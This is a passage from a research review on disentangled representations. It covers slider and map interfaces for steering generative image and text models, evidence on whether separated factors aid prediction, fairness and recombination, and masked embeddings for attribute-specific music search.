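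Dang and colleagues found that adding filmstrip previews to sliders changed how people adjusted a face to match a target. With plain sliders, people usually started at the top and tried each slider in turn, and their first moves often took the face further from the target. With filmstrips, they chose sliders in a more varied order and overshot the right setting about 28% less often. The number of actions also stopped growing at around four sliders. There was no significant difference between plain and filmstrip sliders in final accuracy, completion time or reported workload.

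The filmstrips may have been less appealing because their previews took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update. Some people also found the filmstrips distracting. Still, of the 51 people who commented on the two types, 37% said they preferred filmstrips and 8% plain sliders.

### Sliders compared with prompts

Users of current systems can also describe a change in words, but they have to know what they want and how to phrase it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested an alternative for writing, in which the software finds ways a text could vary and offers them as named sliders. The method resembles SliderSpace, which finds the directions in which a model's pictures vary for a single prompt.

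For each prompt, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 different completions. DimSteer averages the activations in the model's 21st layer over each completion, applies PCA to the 30 averages, and keeps the top three components. To name a component, a second language model, Llama 3 8B, reads three completions from each end and describes the most obvious difference in one or two words. It also picks the end with more of that property, and DimSteer reverses the direction if necessary so that moving a slider to the right always means more of it.

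A filter then compares the names and, if two share four consecutive letters, keeps only the component with more variance. It doesn't compare the sliders' effects, so two sliders with different names could do nearly the same thing. For a description of a busy night market, the sliders were "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere". For an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash, they were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

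When the user moves the sliders, the language model rewrites the draft with a change to its activations h at each token t:

hₜ′ = hₜ + ‖hₜ‖ Σₖ αₖv̂ₖ

Here v̂ₖ is the direction for slider k, scaled to length one, and αₖ is the slider's value, between −1.5 and 1.5. At either end of its range, a slider adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation. The interface shows sample text from both ends of each slider and can highlight what changed in the draft. If a property has no slider, the user can type its name, and DimSteer builds a direction from the difference in average activations between contrasting instructions.

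Sixteen people revised five drafts with DimSteer and the same five by prompting. Half the participants used DimSteer first. Four drafts were the same for everyone, and the fifth came from the participant's own prompt. Both interfaces used the same language model and highlighted changes in the same way. In the DimSteer condition, Mallavarapu and Gu asked people to rely on the sliders, although the full system also accepts prompts. Ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

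| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Success | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes per draft (median) | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Revisions per draft (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 writers reported less mental demand and less frustration with the sliders than with prompts. They made more revisions with the sliders but spent about 0.7 minutes on each, compared with 1.6 minutes for each prompt. Their ratings of their own success did not differ reliably, but a study of 16 people could have missed a modest difference. No one else judged the finished texts.

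Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control with them, and only eight would choose them over prompting for their own writing. The eight who preferred prompting liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both at once. Participants had been told to rely on the sliders, which probably made the split closer than it would be for the full system.

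Mallavarapu and Gu mainly wanted to know whether the sliders offered something people would not have requested. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 doubted that they would have thought of these requests themselves when prompting, and the other was neutral.

The participants wrote down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, and their later comments show that this result covers different cases. One had asked for "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as a better word for what they already wanted. Another, who wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, liked the "Dissonance" slider and said they could not have described it, which is closer to a discovery.

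A smaller test suggests that fewer of the names were surprising. Eight other people, shown only the slider names for the four shared prompts, said they would have thought of 52% of DimSteer's names without help. The two groups answered different questions, but people's ratings after using a slider may overstate how unexpected it was.

The same eight people compared DimSteer's names with three that GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model, had suggested for each prompt. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They found the individual names about equally useful (81% for DimSteer and 84% for the chat model), but judged 29% of DimSteer's names both useful and unexpected, against 17% of the chat model's. They judged words on a list, so the results don't show whether either set would work well as sliders.

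The main study doesn't show how much the discovery step contributed, because its two conditions differed both in where the suggestions came from and in how people made changes. Sliders for properties picked by a designer or a chat model might reduce effort just as much. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge this, and say that a stronger test would use the same slider interface with controls from different sources.

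### Maps and examples instead of fixed sliders

GANSlider's sliders follow the same directions from every starting face. If the codes of realistic images lie on a curved surface, a straight line fitted to the whole collection may leave that surface, and the images along it may be poor. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses directions that apply only within one neighbourhood.

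One method first estimates how many directions are needed to describe the latent codes in a neighbourhood. It measures how the spread of the codes inside a ball changes as the ball grows. Along a direction of real variation, the spread grows in proportion to the radius. Spread from the surface's curvature grows with the square of the radius, and spread from noise hardly changes. For a StyleGAN2 model of wild animals, this gave an estimate of five dimensions. The method then covers the latent space with overlapping balls and runs PCA in each one. Six local components reproduced the codes more accurately than eight components computed for the whole space.

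In LatentGandr, the user starts from a map of small pictures, one for each neighbourhood, and selects one. LatentGandr then shows grids of images, each varying two local components, and the user clicks an image to set both. Fifteen university students rebuilt six animal pictures with LatentGandr and six with filmstrip sliders, using eight dimensions with each.

The copies were about equally accurate, but LatentGandr took more actions and more time, so its better fit to the codes did not produce better results for users. Li and colleagues suggest that the distance measure missed some of the benefit. They show a picture that looks closer to the target than its score implies, but they did not ask independent judges. The students found the map easier for getting a good start and the sliders easier for fine adjustments. Some suggested choosing a starting picture on the map and refining it with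 sliders.

Some users also want to define the direction themselves. *SemanticSlider3D* makes sliders for 3D objects from a typed attribute. Participants in its user study (2026) wanted to define attributes with images and to move the sliders past their automatically set limits. The system also rewrites the user's request and doesn't show the new wording, so a slider can depart from what the user meant without warning.

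PolyGandr lets people define a direction with examples. In their paper on the system, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, describe a map of thousands of generated images on which the user places three circular lenses. One marks the starting point z₀, and the other two mark opposite examples, such as older and younger faces. The new code is

z = z₀ + α(z₊ − z₋)

and the user sets α with a slider. Each lens stands for a weighted average of the images around it, with closer images counting for more. In one version the weights are inversely proportional to distance, so an image one unit away gets a weight of ¾ and another three units away gets ¼. In a second view, the user can drag these images nearer or further to change the mixture.

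People can repair a side effect of a slider by changing the examples that define its ends. In a demonstration with faces, ageing a woman made her look like a man at the far end of the slider. If men make up 70% of the weight in the older group and 40% in the younger one, the difference between the two averages includes 30% of the step from the average woman to the average man. Raising men's weight in the younger group to 70% would cancel it. Li and colleagues made a similar adjustment by dragging the examples behind the younger end around until the edited face aged and remained female.

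PolyGandr also works with Stable Diffusion XL, which generated 4,000 images of chairs. Averaging two chairs' codes gives a blurred image, so the system adds some noise to the average and runs the denoising steps again. Generating a whole path of images this way takes several seconds.

The evidence for PolyGandr is its developers' demonstrations and a 40-minute session with one engineer. The engineer works on kirigami, in which cuts let a flat sheet unfold into a rigid structure. In this session, the map held 20,000 four-sided shapes for one part of such a structure, and a geometric solver replaced the generative model. The engineer used the map to jump between very different shapes, but preferred to refine a shape by dragging its corners rather than mixing it with neighbouring shapes. The session had no comparison group or performance measure, so it can suggest improvements but can't show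 that a map works better than sliders.

### What people need from a factor

People seem to want controls with names they recognise. When Dang and colleagues asked how to improve the interface, 35% of the 78 respondents suggested labelling the sliders. LatentGandr's users asked for labels too. Ross and colleagues let their students type in labels, and those who used the labelled digit model with five sliders called its switch "number", "digit" or "class". On average, only one in five could name any of the autoencoder's sliders.

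None of these studies gave people the same sliders with and without names, so the benefit of a name is still an inference. A slider that is easy to name may simply have a clear effect already.

The comparison of filmstrips with plain sliders directly tested whether it helps to see an effect in advance. The previews helped people choose their next move but didn't make their final images more accurate. Uneven steps may also make an effect harder to judge, and *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), a review of 51 systems, notes that GANSlider and SliderSpace do not correct for them. Respacing the steps, as in *FreeSliders*, should help, but so far the evidence for it comes from automatic scores.

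Sliders with fewer side effects should also be easier to use, and Ross and colleagues came closest to testing this. People did better with the models that separated the factors better, but those models differed in other ways, including the range of images they could produce and how familiar their factors were. A cleaner test would give people one generator with two sets of sliders, such as the aligned and rotated disc codes, so that both sets could produce the same pictures and only the separation differed.

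In the DimSteer study, 16 people rated whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. The median rating was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral 4, although they rated the labels as accurate. Thirteen used the view that highlights changes, and nine kept it open the whole time they worked with the sliders. People can evidently get useful results from sliders with some side effects, at least when they can see what has changed.

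Tasks that ask people to rebuild a target can't show whether a factor is relevant to a person's goal, because the experimenter chooses the target and makes sure the sliders can reach it or come close. DimSteer's participants rated relevance directly and gave high ratings, but they had no irrelevant sliders for comparison. The kirigami engineer gave an example of what can be missing. The map arranged the parts by shape, which helped with finding families of shapes, but an engineer choosing a part also needs to know how stiff it is and whether it will buckle under load.

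## Whether separated factors help prediction

Separated factors can serve as sliders, but Bengio and colleagues wanted them mainly as inputs for classifiers and other predictors. Their argument suggests that a predictor should need fewer labelled examples when the factors are separated. If one number in a code holds a disc's size, a predictor of size can learn to use that number and ignore the rest, whereas if the size is spread over ten numbers, the predictor has to learn how to combine all ten.

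### Predictors that notice a rotation

Whether the argument holds depends on the predictor. Ridge regression is a linear predictor that chooses its weights to minimise the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The ideal weights for predicting size are (1, 0) for the aligned disc code (size and position) and (0.71, −0.71) for the rotated one (right edge and left edge). The squares add up to 1 in both cases. Every set of weights for the aligned code has a counterpart for the rotated code that makes the same predictions and incurs the same penalty. Training on the same examples therefore gives the same predictions from either code, regardless of the number of examples. Ridge regression has no built-in assumption that position is irrelevant, so it has to learn this from the data even when position has a number to itself.

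A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so the choice of axes affects how well it predicts. Suppose the task is to predict whether a disc is larger than average. With the aligned code, one threshold on the first number always gives the right answer. With the rotated code, a disc is larger than average when b₁ exceeds b₂, which no single threshold on either number can express. The best single threshold, b₁ > 0, is right 75% of the time. Splitting each side again with a threshold on b₂ raises this to 87.5%. Further thresholds approximate the diagonal boundary more closely, but the tree needs training examples to place each one.

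The lasso also depends on the axes, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the aligned code and 1.41 for the rotated one. Even ridge regression has a penalty twice as large with the anchored code (size and left edge) as with the aligned code, because predicting position from the anchored code takes weights of (1, 1).

Most of the evidence comes from training many models and checking whether those with higher disentanglement scores also support better predictions. The models also differ in other ways, especially in how much information about the image their codes hold, so a correlation doesn't show that separation caused the better predictions.

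### Learning from fewer labels

In their study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues also trained predictors to recover the factors from each model's latent code, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. To measure how well a code supports learning from few labels, they divided average accuracy with 100 labels by average accuracy with 10,000.

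Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Accuracy itself rose with most of the scores on the dSprites variants and to some degree on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weak or missing on other datasets. Even where accuracy and the scores rose together, the scores may partly have measured how much information a code held.

The ratio of accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000 is an awkward measure because it can be higher for a code that is less accurate at both sizes. A code with accuracies of 40% and 50% has a ratio of 0.8, while one with 70% and 100% has a ratio of 0.7. Locatello and colleagues also warned that their models did not reliably separate the factors, so better models might give a different answer. The abstract of the longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says more cautiously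 that more disentanglement does not seem to "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

### Abstract visual reasoning

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) uses a harder task than recovering a single factor. Its puzzles are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses it from six candidates. One, two or three factors, such as the wall colour and the object's shape, stay constant along each row. The wrong candidates are copies of the right one, altered to break this pattern, so the solver has to compare pictures factor by factor.

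"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" reports training 360 VAEs of several kinds on single images from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. The study then froze the encoders and trained ten reasoning networks on each model's codes, 3,600 in all. Every training step used new puzzles, so the number of steps measures how many examples a network had seen.

During the first 20,000 steps, reasoning was much more accurate on both datasets with models that scored well on Kim and Mnih's least-variance vote. The correlation was slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement and fairly weak for the mutual information gap. Reconstruction error, which shows how much information a code holds, was a poorer predictor at this stage. By 100,000 steps, the strong correlation with disentanglement had disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Each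 step used 32 puzzles, so the first 20,000 steps covered 640,000 puzzles, which are "few samples" only relative to the 3.2 million in the full run.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images that share most of their factors. The benefit again appeared only with fewer examples. In that case, models with a lower reconstruction loss on the pairs supported more accurate reasoning. Since that loss requires no factor labels, it could help a team choose which models to keep.

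In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation for these correlations. They trained 360 VAEs designed for separation and 360 models with BYOL, a method that learns similar codes for altered copies of a picture and has no term that encourages separation. For each model, they then trained five relation networks, the type van Steenkiste and colleagues had used, and five transformers on its codes. The table shows the average accuracy for the best model of each kind.

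| Pictures | Reasoning network | Best VAE | Best BYOL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Relation network | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Modified dSprites | Relation network | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Modified dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

These VAEs scored between 0.29 and 0.68 on a measure of disentanglement that allows comparison between codes of different lengths, while the BYOL models scored only 0.12 or 0.13. The BYOL models did not learn noticeably more slowly either.

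Nai and colleagues also measured how accurately logistic regression could read the factors from each code. For VAEs on Shapes3D with the relation network, the rank correlation between this accuracy and reasoning accuracy after 2,000 steps was 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the least-variance vote and 0.30 for DCI. They then compared each model with five models that had similar logistic regression accuracy. The correlation for the least-variance vote fell to 0.26 after 1,000 steps, 0.19 after 2,000 and 0.10 after 10,000. The DCI correlations at the same steps were 0.19, 0.08 and −0.08.

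The logistic regression measure is called "informativeness", but it also depends on how a code stores the information, because a linear classifier can't recover a factor that is stored in a tangled, nonlinear way. Rotating the code doesn't change the measure, so the results fit the disc example, in which a predictor that can take weighted sums gains nothing from alignment with the axes. The matched comparison could still understate the value of training for separation. If that training makes factors easier to recover, comparing only models whose factors are equally easy to recover removes part of its benefit.

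The same may be true of large pretrained models. Nai and colleagues point out that contrastive methods, which learn by comparing altered copies of pictures, achieve strong results on many tasks without fully separating the factors. Measurements by Plachouras and colleagues on large image and speech models also suggest that models can perform well while organising information in quite different ways. Neither observation shows whether the same models would do better with more separation.

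### Fairness

A predictor's answers may depend on a sensitive factor that should be irrelevant to them. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied whether separating factors reduces this dependence when the sensitive factor is unrecorded, for instance for privacy reasons. They call a predictor fair if it gives each answer equally often for every value of the sensitive factor (demographic parity). They measure unfairness by how far the distribution of answers shifts, on average, when the sensitive factor takes a particular value.

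Suppose the predictor estimates whether a disc is large, and position is the sensitive factor. Size and position are independent, but the one-threshold tree on the rotated code classifies 75% of the discs on the right as large and 25% of those on the left. It classifies half of all discs as large, so its unfairness is 0.25. The same kind of tree on the aligned code has an unfairness of zero.

Even the best possible predictor can be unfair. Suppose 60% of the discs are small, and a screen hides every disc on the right. The best guess for every hidden disc is "small", so the predictor labels 40% of the discs on the left as large but none of those on the right. As Locatello, Abbati and colleagues note, changing the representation may not help in such cases.

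Their experiments used 12,600 VAEs from the earlier large study. For each model and each pair of factors, they trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict one factor, treating the other as sensitive. This produced more than 90,000 predictors. Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the factors were independent. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to be fairer on every dataset. DCI had the strongest link with fairness, and modularity was the only one of the six scores without a consistent link.

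But more accurate predictors also tended to be fairer. When the researchers compared each model with five others of similar accuracy, the link between separation and fairness weakened. It mostly held, except for several scores on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and two on Shapes3D. Nai and colleagues later found that how easily the factors could be read was the best guide in the fairness task as well.

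The experiment does not show what happens when the target and the sensitive factor are related, as they often are in society. A predictor could then gain accuracy by using the number that encodes the sensitive factor, however well the code separates it. Separation would at least make that number easier to remove, provided someone knew which one it was.

### Orthogonal but entangled codes

In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) argue that disentanglement scores measure the wrong property. In their view, different factors should occupy perpendicular directions in the code, whether or not those directions line up with the axes.

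A factor's directions come from a network trained to repeatedly remove one dimension from the code, each time the one that matters least for predicting the factor. The directions are perpendicular, and each is weighted by how much the prediction worsens without it. The orthogonality score for two factors is 1 minus the weighted overlap between their directions. If each factor has a single direction and the angle between the two is θ, the score is 1 − cos²θ.

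The directions for size and position are perpendicular in the rotated disc code, so its orthogonality score is 1. They meet at 45 degrees in the anchored code, so its score is 0.5. DCI disentanglement reverses the ranking, with 0 for the rotated code and 0.41 for the anchored code. For ridge regression, the orthogonality score ranks the codes correctly, because only the anchored code makes position harder to predict.

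One of their tests changed only the rotation. They built ten-number codes in which each of five factors depended on its own pair of numbers, then rotated the codes at random. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.99 to 0.21, while orthogonality stayed at 0.98 and the probes' score for predicting the factors stayed at 1.00. Because prediction was already essentially perfect, this test could not show whether rotation matters when labels are scarce.

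The rest of their evidence comes from 2,160 trained VAEs, covering six datasets, six methods, six penalty strengths and ten random seeds. They trained three kinds of predictor to recover the factors from each VAE's code and calculated how closely each score correlated with prediction performance. The table averages these correlations over the six datasets.

| Predictor | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap | Orthogonality |
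|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.44 |

The pattern matches the theory. For random forests, which are made of trees, DCI was the better predictor of performance on most datasets. For logistic regression and the neural network, orthogonality was better. However, the correlations varied widely between datasets. For random forests on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, the correlation between DCI and performance was −0.52. For the neural network on a coloured version of dSprites, every score had a negative correlation with performance, including orthogonality at −0.25.

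Using an orthogonal code as a set of controls still requires labels to find the directions. Geyer and colleagues reply that disentangled codes have the same problem, because choosing a well-separated model also requires some knowledge of the factors. With that knowledge, one can rotate an orthogonal code so that its axes line up with the factors. This is a good answer for prediction, where labels are available anyway, but a weaker one for sliders, because without labels each control in a rotated code changes two things. Alignment also helps tree-based predictors, and probably the lasso when only a few of the code's many numbers matter.

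### A diffusion model with 100 labels

Newer models can separate the factors of artificial datasets much better than the VAEs in these studies. In *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024), an encoder turns each image into several units, each a list of 32 numbers, and a diffusion model uses them to rebuild the image from noise.

One added technique pulls each unit towards the centre of a cluster of similar values, so that red and blue objects, for instance, fall in clearly separate regions. The other randomly blocks some of the connections that carry details of the noisy image through the network, which makes the model rely more on the units.

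They tested the codes with gradient-boosted trees, using the ratios Locatello and colleagues had introduced to compare performance with 100 or 1,000 labels to performance with 10,000. MPI3D-toy contains simplified renderings of a robot arm.

| Pictures | Method | DCI disentanglement | Ratio with 100 labels | Ratio with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | DisDiff | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
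| Shapes3D | FDAE | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D | EncDiff | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D | Jun and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D-toy | DisDiff | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| MPI3D-toy | EncDiff | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| MPI3D-toy | Jun and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The new method had the best ratios on both datasets, but a lower DCI score than EncDiff on both. On Shapes3D, the other three methods ranked in the same order on DCI as on the ratio with 100 labels. On MPI3D-toy, EncDiff had twice DisDiff's DCI score but the same ratio with 100 labels. On the least-variance vote, the new method beat EncDiff on MPI3D-toy (0.93 against 0.87) and tied with it on Shapes3D.

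The clusters may explain more of the gain than separation does. A tree can distinguish red from blue with one threshold if they lie far apart, but needs many examples to find a boundary between colours that blend together. The researchers also chose a predictor that benefits from alignment with the axes, so the results may not hold for linear predictors or neural networks.

### Unseen combinations

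A dataset rarely contains every combination of factors. Ten factors with five values each can combine in almost ten million ways. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains that separated codes should help here too. Suppose the training pictures include large discs and discs on the far right, but no large discs on the far right. An entangled code may give this new combination values unlike any in training, whereas each number in a separated code will have a value like those in training, so a predictor that uses one number at a time should still work.

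The claim goes back at least to *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, which described a model as understanding the factors if it can recombine values it has learned. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported an encouraging result with handwritten digits. A model trained without certain combinations, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, could still reconstruct them.

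The argument assumes that the rest of the model will handle the new combination, but separating the factors during training doesn't guarantee this. The encoder may give the wrong code to a picture unlike any it has seen, and the generator may draw an incorrect picture from two numbers it has never received together.

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested models with different degrees of separation on several kinds of generalisation, including an easier and a harder form of recombination. Separation was not enough for the harder forms, even when the generator received perfectly separated factor values directly, without an encoder. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across trained models, because the separation was perfect by design. It shows that a generator can fail on a new combination even when it receives the right code.

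In 2021, Schott and colleagues found moderate success on simple artificial pictures such as Shapes3D, but much worse results on more realistic pictures and under harder conditions. Some earlier successes may have come from tests that left out only a few combinations of factors, so every missing picture had close neighbours in the training data.

One proposed explanation for why disentangled models struggle with new combinations of factors is that they do not divide an image into its parts (*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, 2024). Such a model may be unable to move an object without changing its shape or colour if it has never seen that shape in that colour. Recombination is hardest when factors interact, as when a light's position and a pendulum's angle together determine the shadow. Seeing each factor vary on its own doesn't teach a model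 their combined effect. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), which focuses on such cases, still describes the relationship between disentanglement and recombination as unclear.

Real settings also change in ways unrelated to the factors of interest. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, scaled up disentangled learning to a new robotic dataset and studied how pretrained codes affect robots' performance outside their training conditions. An encoder that separates the factors on familiar images can fail to separate them on unfamiliar ones, and a predictor trained on its codes then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Träuble, Dittadi and others tested pretrained codes both in simulation and on real robots, and Nai and colleagues describe the findings as closely aligned with their own. A high disentanglement score on the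 training images therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot will work well under different lighting or with new objects.

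## Searching by one chosen attribute

A predictor trained on labelled examples can learn which combination of numbers in a code matters, so it often works even when the code is entangled. Search by example usually involves no such training. An encoder turns every item in a collection into a code, called an embedding, and the system returns the items whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's example. The system thus uses distance to measure similarity, but items can be similar in several ways. A video editor replacing a song may want another with the same tempo or another with the same mood, and a single distance mixes the two in proportions the editor did not choose.

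### Masks over an embedding

Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, gave one image encoder several distances. For each attribute c they added a mask m_c, a list of non-negative weights with one entry for each number in the embedding. The distance between items i and j with respect to attribute c is

D_c(i, j) = ‖f(xᵢ) ⊙ m_c − f(xⱼ) ⊙ m_c‖

Here f(x) is the embedding of item x, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. Training uses triplets, each made of an anchor a, an item p that matches it in the attribute and an item n that does not. It minimises

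max(0, D_c(a, p) − D_c(a, n) + h)

which is zero once the matching item is closer than the other by at least the margin h.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers, two for tempo and two for mood. Song A is (1, 2, 4, 1), song B is (1, 3, 1, 5) and song C is (4, 6, 4, 3).

| Mask | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5.10 | 5.39 | B |
| Tempo (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | B |
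| Mood (0, 0, 1, 1) | 5 | 2 | C |

The unmasked result is nearly arbitrary, because raising the weight on the mood numbers from 1 to 1.07 would make C the nearest song. A user could set that weight with a slider.

The same songs show why a single distance is hard to train. One triplet matches A with B on tempo, and another matches A with C on mood. Without masks, the two losses add up to at least 2h, reaching that minimum when B and C lie about equally far from A. Training therefore reduces the differences that a search needs. With masks, both losses can be zero.

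Masks, like decision trees, depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole embedding leaves every unmasked distance unchanged, but a mask on the first number of the rotated disc code would compare right edges instead of sizes. Only the division into blocks matters to a mask, so mixing the two tempo numbers with each other would do no harm. A mask also avoids the main difficulty with sliders for generated images, because it acts directly on the ranking and doesn't need a generator to respond to it.

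Veit and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 photographs of shoes, using four attributes: type, intended gender, heel height and fastening. A single network without masks got 23.72% of the test triplets wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Four specialist networks, one per attribute, got 11.35% wrong. One network with fixed masks, each covering 16 of the embedding's 64 numbers, got 10.79% wrong, and learned masks reduced this to 10.73%. So most of the gain came from no longer forcing contradictory triplets into one distance, and the masked network had about a quarter of the specialists' parameters.

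The contradictions also damaged the rest of the network. Veit and colleagues reused the trained features to recognise 30 shoe brands. The original network, trained only on general photographs, reached 54.00% accuracy. Further training without masks lowered this to 49.08%, while training with masks lowered it only to 53.67%, so the masks prevented most of the loss.

The user must name an attribute that has a mask. Tan, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Similarity Conditions Without Explicit Supervision*, removed this requirement with a small network that weights each mask based on the items being compared. This suits tasks such as matching clothes into an outfit, but the user can no longer choose the attribute.

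### Music similarity in 2020 and 2021

Lee, Bryan and colleagues (2020) applied the masks to music in *Disentangled Multidimensional Metric Learning for Music Similarity*. They assigned 64 numbers each to genre, mood, instruments and tempo. Two songs counted as similar in tempo if they were within five beats per minute of each other, and similar in another attribute if they shared a listener's tag for it.

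Using only the block of numbers that matched the chosen attribute, the model ranked 83.2% of the test triplets correctly, compared with 71.8% for four specialist networks. Separating the attributes with masks during training also improved searches over the whole embedding, raising accuracy from 67.9% to 71.6%. For tempo, however, accuracy over the whole embedding fell from 87.5% to 78.3%, probably because tempo had dominated the undivided embedding at the expense of the other attributes.

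Masks did not improve the model's agreement with listeners. Lee and colleagues asked people which of two songs sounded more like a third, and kept the 879 triplets on which at least 90% of them agreed. The model matched the listeners' choice 76.6% of the time without masks and 76.3% with them. Adding training triplets in which the matching item was another excerpt from the same song tuned the model to overall resemblance and raised agreement to 79.2%. However, its accuracy at finding songs that share one attribute, using the matching block, fell from 83.2% to 79.0%.

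Lee, Bryan and colleagues then compared three ways of training in *Metric Learning vs Classification for Disentangled Music Representation Learning* (2020), replacing tempo with era. Using the whole embedding, they measured the share of a song's tags that its nearest neighbour also had. Separation raised this from 31.8% to 36.5% for training on triplets. The other two methods, which learn from all of a song's tags at once, were already better, and separation hardly changed their results (45.0% to 44.7% and 43.8% to 44.7%). These are retrieval results, which the teapot experiments of Eastwood and Williams lacked, but they suggest that separation improves general retrieval mostly by making up for a weakness of triplet training.

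Ribecky, Abeßer and Lukashevich (2021), in *Multi-Input Architecture and Disentangled Representation Learning for Multi-Dimensional Modeling of Music Similarity*, used the masks to test which attributes listeners respond to. Their embedding had a block for each of six attributes, and they compared its rankings with people's judgements on 426 triplets. All six blocks together agreed with people 83.8% of the time. Era alone reached 75.6%, genre and mood 75.4% each, and tempo only 58.0%. Searching by tempo is therefore a poor substitute for searching by overall resemblance, though someone who asks for the same tempo isn't looking for overall resemblance.

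### Masks on frozen audio models

These networks were trained on audio from scratch. Large pretrained models now supply good embeddings without further training, and Brandão, Merlin and Silva (2026), in *Exploring Post-Hoc Disentanglement of Audio Foundation Models for Music Similarity*, tested whether masks could separate the attributes in those embeddings afterwards. They froze CLAP (a counterpart of CLIP for sound) and two music models, MERT and MuQ, then trained masks for genre, instruments and mood on about 55,700 tracks, with or without a small network between the frozen model and the masks.

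Masks alone raised CLAP's average accuracy on triplets only from 69.3% to 71.6% and left MERT and MuQ almost unchanged. Adding just one trained layer produced clear gains. The table shows results with two layers and fixed masks that each cover a third of the numbers. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, for the two attributes that a mask is not meant for.

| Model | Original embedding | Trained layers, no mask | Trained layers, matching mask | Effect of a mask on the other attributes |
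|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 69.3% | 71.7% | 72.7% | −3.9 |
| MERT | 58.1% | 68.4% | 68.6% | −3.1 |
| MuQ | 64.3% | 69.4% | 70.3% | −6.2 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the trained layers, although they were trained with the masks in place. The masks themselves added a point or less for the matching attribute and mainly made the embedding worse at the others. Brandão and colleagues conclude that masking suppresses interference between attributes instead of adding information about the chosen one.

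Any third of the numbers did fairly well on every attribute. With CLAP, the third reserved for genre ranked 71.6% of the instrument triplets correctly, compared with 74.1% for the third reserved for instruments. The researchers infer that the original embeddings store the same information repeatedly. They applied fixed masks only after the trained layers, so the evidence about the original embeddings is indirect. On a second collection not used in training, MERT kept its gain, but MuQ with these settings did slightly worse than its original embedding (69.1% against 70.0%).

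A stronger form of separation gives each attribute its own small network. *MERIT* (Roy, Liang and Herremans, 2026) does this for melody, rhythm and timbre on top of frozen MERT. To get triplets that differ in one factor, it uses a music generator to create new pieces that keep a recording's melody or its drum part. On test triplets made the same way, each network was at least 99.6% accurate for its own factor and between 47.7% and 71.6% accurate for the others.

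Gains were smaller on real recordings. The rhythm network distinguished ballroom dances better than unmodified MERT (88.0% against 78.0%), but the timbre network was no better at telling instruments apart (78.9% against 79.8%). On pairs of cover songs, the melody network did worse than MERT (63.4% against 66.1%). The training pairs may partly explain these results. Listeners rated the pairs that shared a melody at 60 out of 100 for similar melody and 53 for similar rhythm, so the generator had not isolated melody very well.

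Another option is to separate the sound before encoding it. Vohra and Akama (2026), in *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings*, split songs into instruments with existing software, embedded each part, and learned a weight for each. This raised agreement with listeners from 86.8% to 90.4% for MuQ but did not help CLAP. The test had only about 330 triplets of synthesised music, and accuracy varied by two or three points between random splits of the data. A producer who cares mostly about the drums, for instance, could still use the weights directly as sliders.

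### A fashion search with one slot per attribute

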